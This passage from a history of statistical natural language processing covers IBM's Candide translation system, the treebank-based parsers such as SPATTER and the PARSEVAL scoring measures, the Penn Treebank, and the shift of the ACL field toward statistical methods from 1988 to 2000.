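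We would expect this pattern from the formula. The fluency judges saw only the English, and P(E) measures how probable the English is without reference to the French. Adequacy depends much more on P(F | E), and most of Candide's translation models treated each English word as if it produced its French words independently of its neighbours. They gave *run* the same translation probabilities in *run the program* and *run the race*, although the two phrases need different translations of it. A language model does not penalize a fluent sentence that uses *run* in the wrong sense. ARPA compared whole systems, and nobody scored Candide without its language model, so the evaluations fit this explanation but do not prove it.

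Non-statistical systems could also produce fluent translations. In a January 1994 test with 20 new articles and 30 judges, a commercial system called XLT scored highest on both measures, with 0.554 for fluency and 0.786 for adequacy, against 0.524 and 0.638 for Candide. Candide's scores look lower than in 1993 because the organisers changed the scale. On the original five-point ratings, its averages rose from 2.9 to 3.1 for fluency and from about 3.35 to 3.55 for adequacy. Candide was more useful as an assistant. In the 1993 tests, people who started from its drafts took 62.5 percent as long as people who translated by themselves, with about the same quality.

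### Stone soup

Yorick Wilks, who had worked on translation using hand-coded knowledge since the 1970s, attacked IBM's approach while admitting that it had done better than many sceptics expected. His *Developments in MT Research in the US* (1993) argues that purely statistical translation had stalled at about 40 percent of sentences translated correctly, and that IBM had then added whatever helped from the systems it claimed to replace. He compared this to stone soup, the folk tale in which a stone supposedly makes the soup but all the flavour comes from the other ingredients. A later version of the paper is titled *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994).

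IBM's researchers added linguistic knowledge to Candide. Mercer typed in the forms of 12,000 French verbs from a standard reference book, and Brown studied transformational grammar, which Chomsky had proposed to overcome the limits of context-free rules. Earlier versions of Candide had to learn separately that *speaks* goes with *parle* and *speak* with *parlent*. Berger and colleagues describe a later version that tagged the French words with a hidden Markov model, then replaced each verb with its infinitive and a tense marker. It also rearranged English to look more like French, so that *my aunt's pen* took roughly the order of *le stylo de ma tante*, and it translated names and numbers by rule. In IBM's own test, Candide translated 45 of 100 short Hansard sentences correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993. Berger and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from linguistics and how much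 from better statistics, such as new models that took a word's context into account.

Wilks also accused IBM of arguing against linguistic methods in bad faith, which is hard to reconcile with what the group had published. In its 1988 paper, the group said that leaving out conventional grammar was "not essential", and in its 1990 paper it announced plans for both word forms and grammars. Brown later said that the group had nothing against linguistics and simply didn't know any.

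Some of Wilks's other objections have held up better than his ceiling. He was wrong that a window of four words would be computationally prohibitive, since by 2006 Google had released counts of five-word sequences. But he was right that the method depended on large bilingual texts, which few pairs of languages had, and that paying translators to produce them would change its economics. He also gave the example *The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall*. To translate *several* into a language that marks gender, a program has to work out that the women fell, and Wilks could not imagine how any serious statistical method would do it. He conceded that a large enough corpus might in principle cover any such case but doubted that anyone could collect one.

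IBM also wanted to use more context than a trigram model's three-word window. The main translation models in its Candide system took 3,600 processor-hours to train on 2.2 million sentence pairs. A trigram model with over 75 million different trigrams helped Candide choose the 140 most promising English versions of each sentence. Candide then tried changing single words in these versions and made its final choice by scoring the results with a link grammar, which connects words at any distance and has probabilities estimated from text.

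## 1987–1997: Treebanks replace the grammarian in parsing

Candide used a grammar only to choose among finished English sentences. Finding the correct parse was the grammarians' job, and in 1990 they were not doing it well. Black, Lafferty and Roukos (1992) report in *Development and Evaluation of a Broad-Coverage Probabilistic Grammar of English-Language Computer Manuals* that the best of the four parsers they tried in an informal 1990 test on newswire text parsed only 60 percent of the sentences correctly.

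Over the next four years, IBM's group replaced its hand-written grammar with statistics in stages. At first Ezra Black, a linguist in the group, wrote the rules, and it used probabilities only to choose among the parses his rules allowed. By 1994 the group had a parser with no hand-written grammar.

### Scoring a parse

Grammarians did not agree on what a parser should produce. *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (Black, Abney and colleagues, 1991) compared the parses that the developers of nine grammars considered ideal for three sentences. For *The famed Yankee Clipper, now retired, has been assisting as a batting coach*, the nine parses had only two phrases in common, *a batting coach* and *as a batting coach*. Many of the differences were minor, such as whether a grammar treated punctuation marks as separate words or attached them to the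 words they follow.

The developers settled on a scoring procedure, which became known as PARSEVAL. It strips out punctuation and helping verbs such as *has been*, ignores the names of the phrases, and compares the remaining brackets with a parse that a person has drawn. This takes a treebank, a corpus in which people have marked the parse of every sentence. The procedure uses three measures:

- Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are also in the treebank parse.
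- Recall is the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser found.
- Crossing brackets are phrases in the parser's output that partly overlap a treebank phrase, so that neither contains the other.

Take *Print the file in the buffer*, one of the two commands Magerman used to illustrate ambiguity. The file is in the buffer, so the correct parse groups the two:

```
correct    [Print [[the file] [in the buffer]]]
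parse A    [Print [the file] [in the buffer]]
parse B    [[Print [the file]] [in the buffer]]
```

| | Precision | Recall | Crossing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Parse B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 |

Parse A wrongly attaches *in the buffer* to *print*, yet none of its brackets cross. In parse B, *Print the file* overlaps *the file in the buffer*, so there is one crossing. A parse with no inner brackets would also have no crossings. Magerman therefore called the crossing measure misguided when used without the other two measures. He reported it anyway, because IBM had scored Black's grammar only by the share of sentences with no crossing brackets.

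### Black's rules with probabilities

IBM's treebank came from the University of Lancaster, whose tagger had been a forerunner of Church's. Sampson recalls in *Reflections of a dendrographer* that he joined a project there in 1983 to parse text with statistics. By 1988 IBM was paying for the work, according to Beale's *Lexicon and grammar in probabilistic tagging of written English*. The Lancaster team parsed about 35,000 sentences (420,000 words) from computer manuals for Black's project. Their "skeleton" parses marked the obvious phrases and left out anything controversial or doubtful.

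IBM chose manuals because they were plentiful and used a broad but not unlimited range of sentences. The group started with sentences of 7 to 17 words and a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Black could study about 25,000 of the parsed sentences, but never those in the test sets.

He wrote about 700 rule templates with features like those in a definite clause grammar. A single template could stand for more than a hundred ordinary rules. He had to raise the grammar's coverage without increasing the number of parses it allowed, which was about 34 for a 12-word sentence.

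The group used statistics to choose among the 34 parses. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, every rule has a probability, and the probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The group estimated the rule probabilities with a procedure related to Baum's for hidden Markov models, counting only parses that agreed with the Lancaster brackets. A parse was considered correct if none of its brackets crossed the treebank's. The grammar allowed a correct parse for 95 or 96 percent of new sentences, and the most probable parse was correct for 73 to 75 percent.

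The method has a blind spot, which Magerman's two commands expose. In *Print the file on the printer*, the last phrase belongs with *print* instead of *file*. Suppose the rules have these invented probabilities:

```
VerbPhrase  →  Verb NounPhrase PrepPhrase     0.2
VerbPhrase  →  Verb NounPhrase                0.5
NounPhrase  →  NounPhrase PrepPhrase          0.3

attach to "print":   0.2
attach to "file":    0.5 × 0.3  =  0.15
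```

All the other rules are the same in both parses, so the parser attaches the phrase to *print*. It does this for both commands, because its choice doesn't depend on whether the last word is *printer* or *buffer*. Different probabilities could reverse the choice, but only for both commands at once, so the parser always gets one of them wrong.

Black had tried to reduce this problem by adding categories of meaning to the phrase labels. Without them, the parser interpreted *Enter the name of the system you want to connect to* to mean that the user connects to the name. With them, it correctly interpreted the sentence to mean that the user connects to the system, because it had learned from the treebank which kinds of noun go with verbs like *connect*. Over the whole test set, however, the categories raised the score by only two points.

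### Adding the history of the parse

*Towards History-based Grammars* (Black, Jelinek and colleagues, 1993) kept the hand-written rules but let the probability of each rule depend on its surroundings in the parse tree, including the phrase above it, the rule that produced that phrase, and two important words from that phrase. A prepositional phrase could now have a different probability under *print* than under *file*.

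There were too many combinations of context to count, so a program worked out which ones mattered by growing a decision tree, a series of branching questions that ends in a set of probabilities. The program used 240,000 examples of rules in context, taken from about 9,000 parsed sentences, and the resulting tree had 40,000 nodes.

On 760 new sentences, the parser picked the correct parse 60 percent of the time with the older probabilities and 75 percent with the history-based ones, using the same grammar rules. These figures are lower than those for the earlier tests partly because the phrase labels also had to match. The grammar allowed a correct parse for only 90 percent of the sentences, so no method of choosing among its parses could have scored higher. Black and colleagues proposed leaving the remaining 10 percent to the grammarian. They also found that models with still more context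 did slightly worse, and suspected that the treebank was too small for them.

### SPATTER

In 1994 IBM questioned whether the rules were needed. Jelinek, Lafferty and colleagues (1994), in *Decision Tree Parsing using a Hidden Derivation Model*, argued that a written grammar costs effort on top of the treebank and may rule out the correct parse. Magerman's parser SPATTER, short for Statistical Pattern Recognizer, has no list of permitted phrases. It builds a tree upwards from the words by making three kinds of decision:

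- what part of speech a word is
- what label a completed phrase gets
- which way the edge above a word or phrase goes

An edge goes right if the item is the first part of a larger phrase, up if it is a middle part, and left if it is the last part. (Two more values cover a phrase with only one part and the top of the tree.) Once SPATTER has tagged the words and put together *the file* and the prepositional phrase, the two commands require these decisions:

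| Decision | *Print the file in the buffer* | *Print the file on the printer* |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from *Print* | right | right |
| Edge from *the file* | right | up |
| Edge from the prepositional phrase | left | left |
| Label of the phrase this completes | noun phrase | verb phrase |
| Edge from that phrase | left, which completes the verb phrase | none, since this is the top |

The two parses diverge at the edge from *the file*. If the edge goes right, *the file* starts a new noun phrase that will include the buffer. If it goes up, *the file* is the middle part of the verb phrase that *Print* began.

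SPATTER uses a decision tree to find the probability of each direction. The tree's questions can be about the phrase itself, its parts, and the two items on either side of it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after *print* and a noun phrase the edge went right in 70 percent of the treebank's examples if the next word was *in*, but in only 20 percent if it was *on*. A tree with questions about the neighbouring words can then separate the two commands, which no set of rule probabilities could do.

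The program itself chooses the order of the questions, using the treebank. At each branch, it picks the question whose answer most reduces the uncertainty about the decision, measured by Shannon's entropy. For questions about words, another program sorts the vocabulary into classes based on which words occur next to each other, and 30 yes-or-no questions about those classes are enough to identify any word. Since many branches end with few examples, the program smooths their probabilities by mixing in those from higher up the tree, much as IBM's language models mixed trigram frequencies with those of shorter sequences.

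The order of the decisions also matters. If SPATTER works strictly from left to right, it has to choose the edge from *the file* when the next two items are the bare words *in* and *the*, so it can't use *buffer* in that choice. The version in Magerman's dissertation could postpone the choice until it had built *in the buffer*. Jelinek and colleagues found that working strictly from left to right lowered the share of exactly correct parses by about two percentage points, but needed far less computing.

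The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of the decisions that build it, and SPATTER searches for the most probable parse. No rule stops it from building an absurd phrase. In *press the carriage restore key to advance the paper to the next form*, it tagged *restore* as a verb and labelled *key to advance the paper to the next form* a relative clause. It gave this parse a probability of 0.029 and the correct parse, which it also found, 0.023.

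### 69 against 78 percent

Magerman trained SPATTER on about 28,000 of the Lancaster sentences and tested it on 1,473 others, which ranged from 3 to 30 words and averaged 13.7. SPATTER produced a parse with no crossing brackets for 78 percent of the test sentences. Black's grammar, which had already run on the same sentences, did so for 69 percent.

Accounts of this result differ. In the body of the dissertation, Magerman gives the 78 percent for sentences of up to 25 words. Roukos (1994), in *Automatic Extraction of Grammars From Annotated Text*, reports the same score for 1,100 test sentences of up to 25 words. Magerman (1995), in *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, gives 76 percent for all 1,473 test sentences. The lead over the grammar is therefore seven to nine points.

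Estimates of the time spent on Black's grammar vary more. The dissertation puts it at the better part of a decade and the 1995 paper at more than ten years, but Roukos writes of more than three years, as do Jelinek and colleagues. The shortest estimate fits Black's own account, in which work on the manuals had begun about a year before early 1992. The longer estimates may include earlier versions of the grammar.

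Black's grammar used its simple rule probabilities in this comparison. The history-based model had since improved the grammar's choices by 15 points on another test, so some of SPATTER's lead may come from using more context, not from dropping the rules. The crossing measure also does not count mistakes like parse A. But SPATTER did at least as well as an expert's grammar without an expert writing rules, which was what Magerman had set out to test.

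A stricter measure gave a much lower score. Only about 35 percent of SPATTER's parses matched the Lancaster annotation exactly, in every bracket, label and part of speech. Not counting errors in parts of speech, just under half did. People did not match each other very often either. Jelinek and colleagues had two annotators parse the same sample of about 1,000 sentences and compared their agreement with a later version of the parser, tested on 1,656 sentences:

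| Sentence length | Two annotators agree exactly | Parser matches the treebank exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 words | 69% | 56% |
| Up to 15 words | 65% | 52% |
| Up to 23 words | 58% | 42% |
| Any length | 53% | 35% |

### The *Wall Street Journal*

Manuals with a small vocabulary were easy to parse, so Magerman moved to newspaper text. The University of Pennsylvania had been building a much larger treebank, the Penn Treebank, since 1989, and about a million words of it came from the *Wall Street Journal*. He trained SPATTER on some 40,000 of the *Journal* sentences. On new sentences of up to 40 words, its precision and recall were both 86 percent. When the labels also had to match, both fell to about 84 percent.

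A shared treebank also allowed researchers to compare parsers directly. Michael Collins's parser, presented in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (1996), relies on relations between pairs of words, such as how likely a phrase built around *profits* is to belong directly to a phrase built around *rose*. Charniak's *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics* (1997) compared a third parser with the other two on the same 2,245 *Journal* sentences of up to 40 words, counting labels in the scores.

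| Parser | Precision | Recall | Sentences with no crossing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magerman | 84.9% | 84.6% | 56.6% |
| Collins | 86.3% | 85.8% | 59.9% |
| Charniak | 87.4% | 87.5% | 62.1% |

Charniak's parser has an explicit context-free grammar, but a program reads the rules off the treebank instead of a person writing them. The phrase *corporate profits*, for example, contributes a rule that a noun phrase can be an adjective plus a plural noun. Charniak suspected that having a grammar had roughly as many disadvantages as advantages. One advantage was that it let the parser record that *give* takes two objects about a quarter of the time, as in *Sue gave the boy the pizza*.

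Missing counts were a problem here too. In *Corporate profits rose*, the parser needs the probability that *profits* is the main word of the subject when the verb is *rose*. That combination never occurs in the training text, but *profits* has a probability of 0.0035 of being the main word of the subject of similar verbs, about six times its probability for noun phrases in general. Charniak combined these estimates by a form of interpolation, as Jelinek and Mercer had.

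### The annotators' hours

Charniak considered building a treebank a Herculean task, and the Penn Treebank team measured how long it took. In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini (1993) report that 4.9 million words had been tagged for part of speech by November 1992, of which 2.9 million also had skeletal parses. Marcus (1993) thanked 14 annotators by name in his final report to the Air Force, which helped fund the project.

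The annotators corrected automatic output instead of working from scratch. In an experiment with four annotators, tagging 1,000 words by hand took 44 minutes on average, while correcting the output of Church's tagger took 20 minutes and left fewer errors. After a month's practice, annotators could correct more than 3,000 words an hour. Parses took longer, at 750 to over 1,000 words an hour after three or four months. Marcus and colleagues calculated that five people working three hours a day would produce about 2.5 million words of parsed text a year.

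At those speeds, correcting the million *Journal* words used to train Charniak's parser would take about 1,330 hours for the parses and 330 for the tags. That is less than one full-time year, compared with at least three for Black's grammar. The estimate leaves out training, proofreading and the design of the annotation scheme, and it covers text that annotators corrected only once. The Lancaster team, which parsed sentences from scratch and rechecked them repeatedly for consistency, must have needed more time per word.

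More people could also work on a treebank at once, whereas Marcus thought a grammar almost had to be written by one person. A single treebank was useful to many researchers. Marcus told the Air Force that about half the papers at a 1993 workshop on large corpora had used the Penn material, and Charniak's comparison was possible only because three researchers had trained on the same sentences. Jelinek and colleagues thought treebanks had more lasting value than particular grammars. Black's project had needed both a treebank and a grammar, since he wrote his rules by studying the Lancaster sentences.

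### Rules in the guidelines

Much of the grammarian's work survived in the treebank. Fidditch, the hand-written parser whose tagging rules Church had wanted to replace, produced the first draft of every Penn parse. It gave one analysis per sentence and left any phrase it couldn't place unattached, so the annotators mainly joined the pieces with a mouse. To keep annotation fast, the project did not require them to make finer distinctions than Fidditch did.

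The annotators followed a manual for everything else, and its instructions were grammatical decisions. For instance, they marked no internal structure in a noun phrase up to its main noun. The project considered having them separate the phrases a verb requires, such as the object of *sees*, from optional additions. But they could not do it consistently, and letting them skip the unclear cases sped them up by 150 to 200 words an hour.

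They could also record that a sentence had no single correct parse. In the phrase *a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago*, *blown ashore* can modify either the boatload or the warriors without changing the meaning. The guidelines let the annotator mark both attachments, whereas a rule-writer would have had to accept two separate parses.

A parser trained on the treebank reproduces these conventions, because its score depends on matching them. It can't learn a distinction the annotators left out. Many users soon wanted richer annotation, according to *Annotating predicate argument structure*, a later paper from the project. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini report that by 1996 the project had marked who did what to whom in over two million words.

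The annotators were less consistent than a set of rules would be. Magerman reported that two annotations of the same sentence at Penn were identical only 23 percent of the time. He blamed the rush to release data and high staff turnover, and found sentences with missing brackets and stray symbols from the automatic parser. Statistical training can tolerate some of this, since an occasional mistake changes a frequency only slightly.

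### Magerman's concession

Magerman had hoped to show that a parser could learn everything from a treebank without a linguist's help. He admitted in the preface to his dissertation that the exact-match score did not prove this, and he concluded that "linguistic input is crucial to natural language parsing". SPATTER had no information about word forms, for example, so what it learned about a singular noun often did not carry over to the plural. He wanted linguists to stop writing large sets of rules and instead identify the kinds of information that help choose a parse. He thought people were much better at noticing what matters than at working out how to apply it.

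He conceded that 10,000 times more data might have made up for SPATTER's simple model of language. But that would have required about half a billion hand-parsed sentences, and he joked that anyone who could collect that many could do without a parser and just use the annotators.

SPATTER already depended on one piece of linguistics, a hand-written table for finding the word that represents each kind of phrase, such as the last noun of a noun phrase or the main verb of a verb phrase. This word is roughly what linguists call the head. The IBM group wrote the table in "the better part of an hour", but Magerman still considered it a blatant violation of his principles. Collins and Charniak also decided in advance how to find the head.

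With only the rules from the treebank and their probabilities, Charniak's parser had 76 percent precision and 72 percent recall. When he let the probability of each rule also depend on the head of the phrase and the kind of phrase above it, precision rose to 84 percent and recall to 83 percent. His later refinements together, including statistics from 30 million words of unparsed newspaper text, added less than four points.

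## 1988–2000: How fast the field changed, and why

Charniak's comparison of three parsers trained on one treebank would have stood out a few years earlier at the field's main conference, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The conference had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later, according to *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021).

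### Counting the papers

Bob Moore, who came from the tradition of formal grammars, and Jelinek separately surveyed the ACL's meetings, and both found a steep rise in the share of statistical papers. Church plotted their results together in his pendulum essay, which is dated 2007 but appeared in 2011. He got the figures from them privately and doesn't explain how either man decided what counted as a statistical paper. A hand-written grammar tested on a treebank, for example, could have been counted either way. Such cases matter most in the middle years, so the graph is more reliable for the start and end of the period than for the pace of change in between.

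In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), Hall, Jurafsky and Manning ran a topic model on about 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, an online archive that also holds the proceedings of COLING and many smaller meetings. A topic model, which resembles Pereira's word classes, assumes that each paper mixes several hidden topics and that each topic makes some words more likely than others. It infers the topics from which words appear in the same papers, ignoring their order. If the model traces 300 of a paper's 1,000 words to one topic, the paper counts as 0.3 for that topic. A topic's strength in a given year is the average of these values over all of that year's papers.

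One topic, which the researchers labelled "probabilistic models", had *model*, *word*, *probability*, *set* and *data* as its most typical words and began to grow around 1988. The researchers then looked at the ten 1988 papers with the highest weights for this topic and a related one on classification and tagging. Five had appeared at COLING, including the IBM translation paper that a reviewer had judged beyond the conference's scope. Three, including Church's tagger, came from a conference on applied language processing in Austin, Texas. Only one, a progress report by Sampson and two colleagues, came from the ACL's meeting. Six of the ten were about speech or came from authors who had already published on speech recognition.

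The date depends partly on choices the researchers made. They kept 36 of the 100 topics from a first run, added ten more by choosing typical words themselves, and started the final run from these 46. The typical words of the probabilistic topic include *number*, *table* and *method*, so a paper about almost any experiment may have counted slightly toward it. The Anthology also leaves out the engineering journals where IBM's speech group published work such as Katz's back-off method. The 1988 date therefore marks when probabilistic methods reached computational linguistics, more than a decade after IBM's speech group took them up.

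Hall and colleagues also found that work on meaning and understanding declined from 1978 to 2001. The decline began ten years before the probabilistic topic started to grow, so statistics cannot have started it. They found that work on syntactic structure peaked around 1985, and work on feature-matching grammars around 1990.

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) traces how researchers moved between topics. It assigns each paper from 1980 to 2008 to topics and counts, for every year, how many people had worked on both topics in each pair, such as tagging and parsing. It then groups years with similar counts into four periods: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008. In the first, people moved mostly between programs for understanding language and topics from linguistics. In the second, they gathered around projects sponsored by the American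 government. In the third, no year closely resembles any other, because people were leaving the government's topics for new ones.

The abrupt changes at 1989 and 1994 may be partly due to which papers the archive contains. From 1989 to 1994, DARPA, the military agency that had funded Harpy under the name ARPA, held a series of workshops on speech and language and strongly encouraged its grantees to take part. The Anthology includes the workshop papers, so the start and end of the series could account for part of the pattern. Hall and colleagues found a spike in speech recognition papers in the same six years and attribute it to the workshops.

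### Text and computers

An explanation of the change needs a cause that was at work by 1988 to account for its start, and one that was still at work after 1994 to account for its completion.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | DARPA starts a new speech recognition programme with common tests |
| 1987 | A slump in funding for artificial intelligence begins |
| 1988 | The probabilistic topic starts to grow in the ACL Anthology |
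| 1989 | DARPA's speech and language workshops begin |
| 1992 | The Linguistic Data Consortium opens |
| 1993 | The slump ends; first workshop on very large corpora |
| 1994 | DARPA's workshops end |
| About 2000 | Very few non-statistical papers remain at the ACL's meeting |

In 1993 Church and Mercer called the availability of massive quantities of text perhaps the most immediate reason for the revival of statistics. A million words had seemed a lot ten years earlier, but by 1993 many places had hundreds of millions or even billions. Some of the first successes did not need that much. Church's part-of-speech tagger used the million-word Brown Corpus, whose compilers had published a book of frequencies in 1982. Bahl and Mercer had built a statistical tagger in 1976. IBM's language models did need more text, and the company had collected over 100 million words, but most other researchers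 had nothing comparable.

Jelinek went to DARPA in 1987 to propose a national corpus, because British researchers were setting out to build one and he thought the United States should have one too. He ruled out IBM as its home because owners of text would charge such a rich company too much for the rights. At the Austin conference in 1988, he asked colleagues from the University of Pennsylvania whether their university could take it on. Charles Wayne, who ran DARPA's speech programme, then called a meeting at Lake Mohonk. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects text and recordings and distributes them to researchers. In 1989, IBM gave its matched English and French sentences from Hansard to an ACL data collection.

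The Consortium opened four years after the change began, too late to have caused it, and Church and Liberman note that most of its collection was still unavailable in the mid-1990s. The Consortium better explains the later years, when groups without IBM's resources took up the same methods.

The effect of faster computers is harder to date. Dragon was far too slow for dictation in 1975, but by 1987 Tangora kept up with the speaker. Church and Liberman quote the neural network researcher Yann LeCun as saying that people will find ways to dismiss good ideas when hardware is too slow. That may describe COLING's reviewer, who complained of the "crude force" of computers. Faster computers made IBM's models possible, but they don't explain why other researchers turned to such models around 1988, because computers had been getting faster for decades and the extra speed helped hand-built parsers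 too.

### Shared tasks

Pierce had written in 1969 that people sold speech recognition to funders with glamour and deceit. Church's tribute to Wayne, *Emerging trends* (2017), credits him with restarting American funding for speech and language in the mid-1980s, after the slump that Pierce's criticisms had brought on. Liberman's obituary, *Fred Jelinek* (2010), describes how Wayne's programme answered Pierce. All the groups worked on the same task with the same training and test material, and an automatic measure, fixed in advance, scored their results. Liberman calls this the common task method and traces it to the way Jelinek's group compared its own algorithms. At first, many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

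The method spread from speech recognition to language understanding. In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task, people asked a program spoken questions about flight schedules and fares, and DARPA tested the systems every year from 1990 to 1994. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), programs read reports of events and filled in forms about them. Only groups that took the test could attend the conferences.

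Testing alone does not favour statistical methods. Harpy had met ARPA's goals with a hand-built grammar, and a commercial system without statistics beat Candide in 1994. But the common task method also supplied training material, which is more useful to a statistical model than to a grammarian, who has to read it. With automatic scoring, a group can see at once whether a small change has helped. Liberman thinks that such small improvements, accumulating over several decades, made speech recognition and machine translation workable without any major breakthrough.

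Outside speech research, common tests were still new when the first statistical papers appeared. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, the record of a December 1988 meeting, reports that researchers had little agreement about training or test sets, and that groups that measured their systems often compared them only with their own earlier versions. Shared tasks therefore cannot explain why Church and the IBM group were already publishing statistical work on tagging and translation. They could have helped the methods spread later, since researchers kept using common test data and scores after DARPA's workshops ended, even when no funder required it.

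Church also points to the slump in funding for artificial intelligence from 1987 to 1993. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and in 1988 an American military programme cancelled new spending on AI. He thinks the slump made researchers receptive to an approach that promised reliable results. The dates fit, but he lists an equally bad slump from 1974 to 1980, after which researchers wrote new kinds of grammar. Wayne had also begun funding speech and language work before the second slump. Its main effect was probably on the terms of the funding he gave. Church believes no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

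### Speech researchers and converts

The arrival of speech researchers best fits the start of the change. They wrote most of the leading papers of 1988, before DARPA's workshops began, and many more followed. Anderson and colleagues found that 25 of the 50 most prolific authors whose first Anthology paper dates from 1989 were speech researchers. After the government's tests ended, 16 of the 25 never published at the ACL's conferences again. The other nine stayed, mainly by moving from speech to language processing.

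Anderson and colleagues conclude that a large percentage of the speech researchers remained, but only nine of 25 did. Even that share is probably too high, because the sample consists of the field's most prolific authors, and people who stay in a field publish more. They also say that the government's programme caused the influx, but they infer this from the timing.

Most of these researchers had therefore gone by the later 1990s, yet statistical papers kept displacing the others. The statistical papers were by other people, at least some of whom, including Church, had changed their minds. Liberman remembers suggesting in the late 1970s, when Church was working on a dissertation at MIT, that Church collect transcriptions and use them to attach probabilities to his rules. Church eventually quoted one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

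Moore first heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that Jelinek's statistical approach could not be useful. He recalls this in Chelba (2010), *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, a collection of memories by colleagues at Google. About five years later he began to meet Jelinek often at DARPA and ACL meetings, and he gradually changed his mind. Pereira also met Jelinek at a DARPA workshop, when he had already begun exploring statistical ideas but was not fully convinced by Jelinek's programme. Memorial tributes tend to be generous, but Moore's account of his own mistake is believable, and it suggests that the workshops helped change researchers' minds as well as producing papers.

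In 1993, researchers who had switched to statistical methods held the first workshop on very large corpora, just before that year's ACL meeting in Columbus, Ohio. Church recalls in *What's Happened Since the First SIGDAT Meeting?* that so many people attended that the organisers would have called it a conference if they had known how many would come. The workshop grew into EMNLP, a conference on empirical methods. Hall and colleagues found that by 2006 its topics were almost the same as those of the ACL's meeting.

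### "Anytime a linguist leaves the group"

Jelinek's remark about linguists is probably the best-known line from these years, but people disagree about its wording. In his essay, Church quotes it as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up." In his later article with Liberman, the remark begins "Every time I fire a linguist" and ends with the performance of the speech recogniser going up.

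The remark seems to come from a talk on measuring the quality of grammars, which Jelinek gave at the December 1988 workshop. When linguists discussed its origin on a mailing list, Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, pointed to this talk but did not know whether Jelinek had published it. *very sad news* (2010), a blog post written after Jelinek's death, lists a 1996 article in which he discussed where the line came from. In 2004, he accepted a prize for his work on language resources with a lecture called "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", which he published under that title in 2005. He accepted the remark as his, with qualifications, and wanted to correct the impression that he disliked linguists.

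The history of Jelinek's group supports him. Its three borrowed linguists had simply gone home. In 1987, the year before the talk, the group commissioned the Lancaster treebank, and it later relied on the linguist Ezra Black for its grammar. Jelinek did have a low opinion of expertise in some jobs. He wanted intelligent native speakers, not linguistic experts, to annotate the treebank, because he cared most about quantity and believed that errors would cancel out. The joke also had some basis in speech recognition, where the group made fewer errors once it stopped relying on phoneticians' descriptions of words.

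Jelinek was critical of statistical models too. In the comments on Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), Liberman recalls that Jelinek's favourite adjective for n-gram models was "moronic". Liberman took this as a challenge to do better. As a student at MIT, Jelinek attended Chomsky's lectures with his wife and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his thesis adviser told him to finish his doctorate in information theory first.

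### Church's regrets

Church came to think that his side had won too completely. He wrote that he and his allies had wanted only "a seat at the table" for a little work of a different kind, but there was now little room for anything else. They had chosen problems, such as tagging, where nearby words settle most cases. He called these problems low-hanging fruit and expected the next generation to run out of them. But students were graduating with a deep knowledge of machine learning and little knowledge of linguistics, and none of the textbooks he checked mentioned Pierce.

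Church describes the field as a pendulum that changes direction every couple of decades. Empiricism, which relies on data, dominated in the 1950s with Shannon and again in the 1990s with IBM and Bell Labs. Rationalism, which he associates with Chomsky and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, dominated in the 1970s, and he suggests that it might return in the 2010s. He admits that he drew the swing to make a point and did not fit it to data. Sparck Jones (1994), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives a less symmetrical history. She divides the years since the late 1940s into four phases with different problems or approaches. The first focused on machine translation, and the second was influenced by artificial intelligence.

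Church and Liberman also judged the scores differently. Liberman thought that fixed tests offered a nearly deceit-proof way to answer Pierce's objections, and that the resulting programs could become instruments for studying language, as the microscope and telescope had been for other sciences. Church wrote in his essay that Pierce would still have been deeply troubled, because numerical evaluations distracted the field from its core scientific questions. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, credits DARPA with requiring systematic evaluations and sustaining them over long programmes. She reports the claim that the evaluations had significantly raised performance, but points out that they were controlled laboratory tests and made very strong assumptions, a caution that recalls Pierce's complaint about accuracy figures.

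Neural networks took over in the 2010s instead of rationalism returning, a turn Church and Liberman call unexpected. They also came to regret describing the field's changes as a pendulum and a rebellion, because several positions can often coexist, sometimes in the same person. They cite Shannon, who used logic to design switching circuits and probability to describe English.

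## 1995–2012: Syntax and neural networks against the trigram

In the late 1990s most speech recognisers still relied on counts of three-word sequences, or trigrams, which IBM had adopted in the 1970s because it lacked a proper grammar. The Penn Treebank now let researchers estimate a grammar from data, and a few built language models that beat the trigram in tests, but hardly anyone used them. Companies instead collected more text and counted longer sequences, and the first models to clearly beat those longer counts contained no grammar.

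### What grammar adds to word prediction

Knowing whether a sentence is grammatical helps little in predicting its words. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) estimates the gain by assuming that knowing whether a sentence has a parse removes one bit of uncertainty about it. In a 20-word sentence, this is 0.05 bits per word, which lowers perplexity by about 3 percent. The estimate is optimistic, because a grammar broad enough to parse nearly all good sentences also parses many bad ones.

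Chen and Goodman called grammaticality irrelevant to language modelling. Their example, *asbestos gallops gallantly*, is grammatical, but a language model should give it a probability near zero because people don't say it. So a parser was useful only if it helped predict particular words better than a trigram model, which uses just the two preceding words.

### Kneser-Ney smoothing

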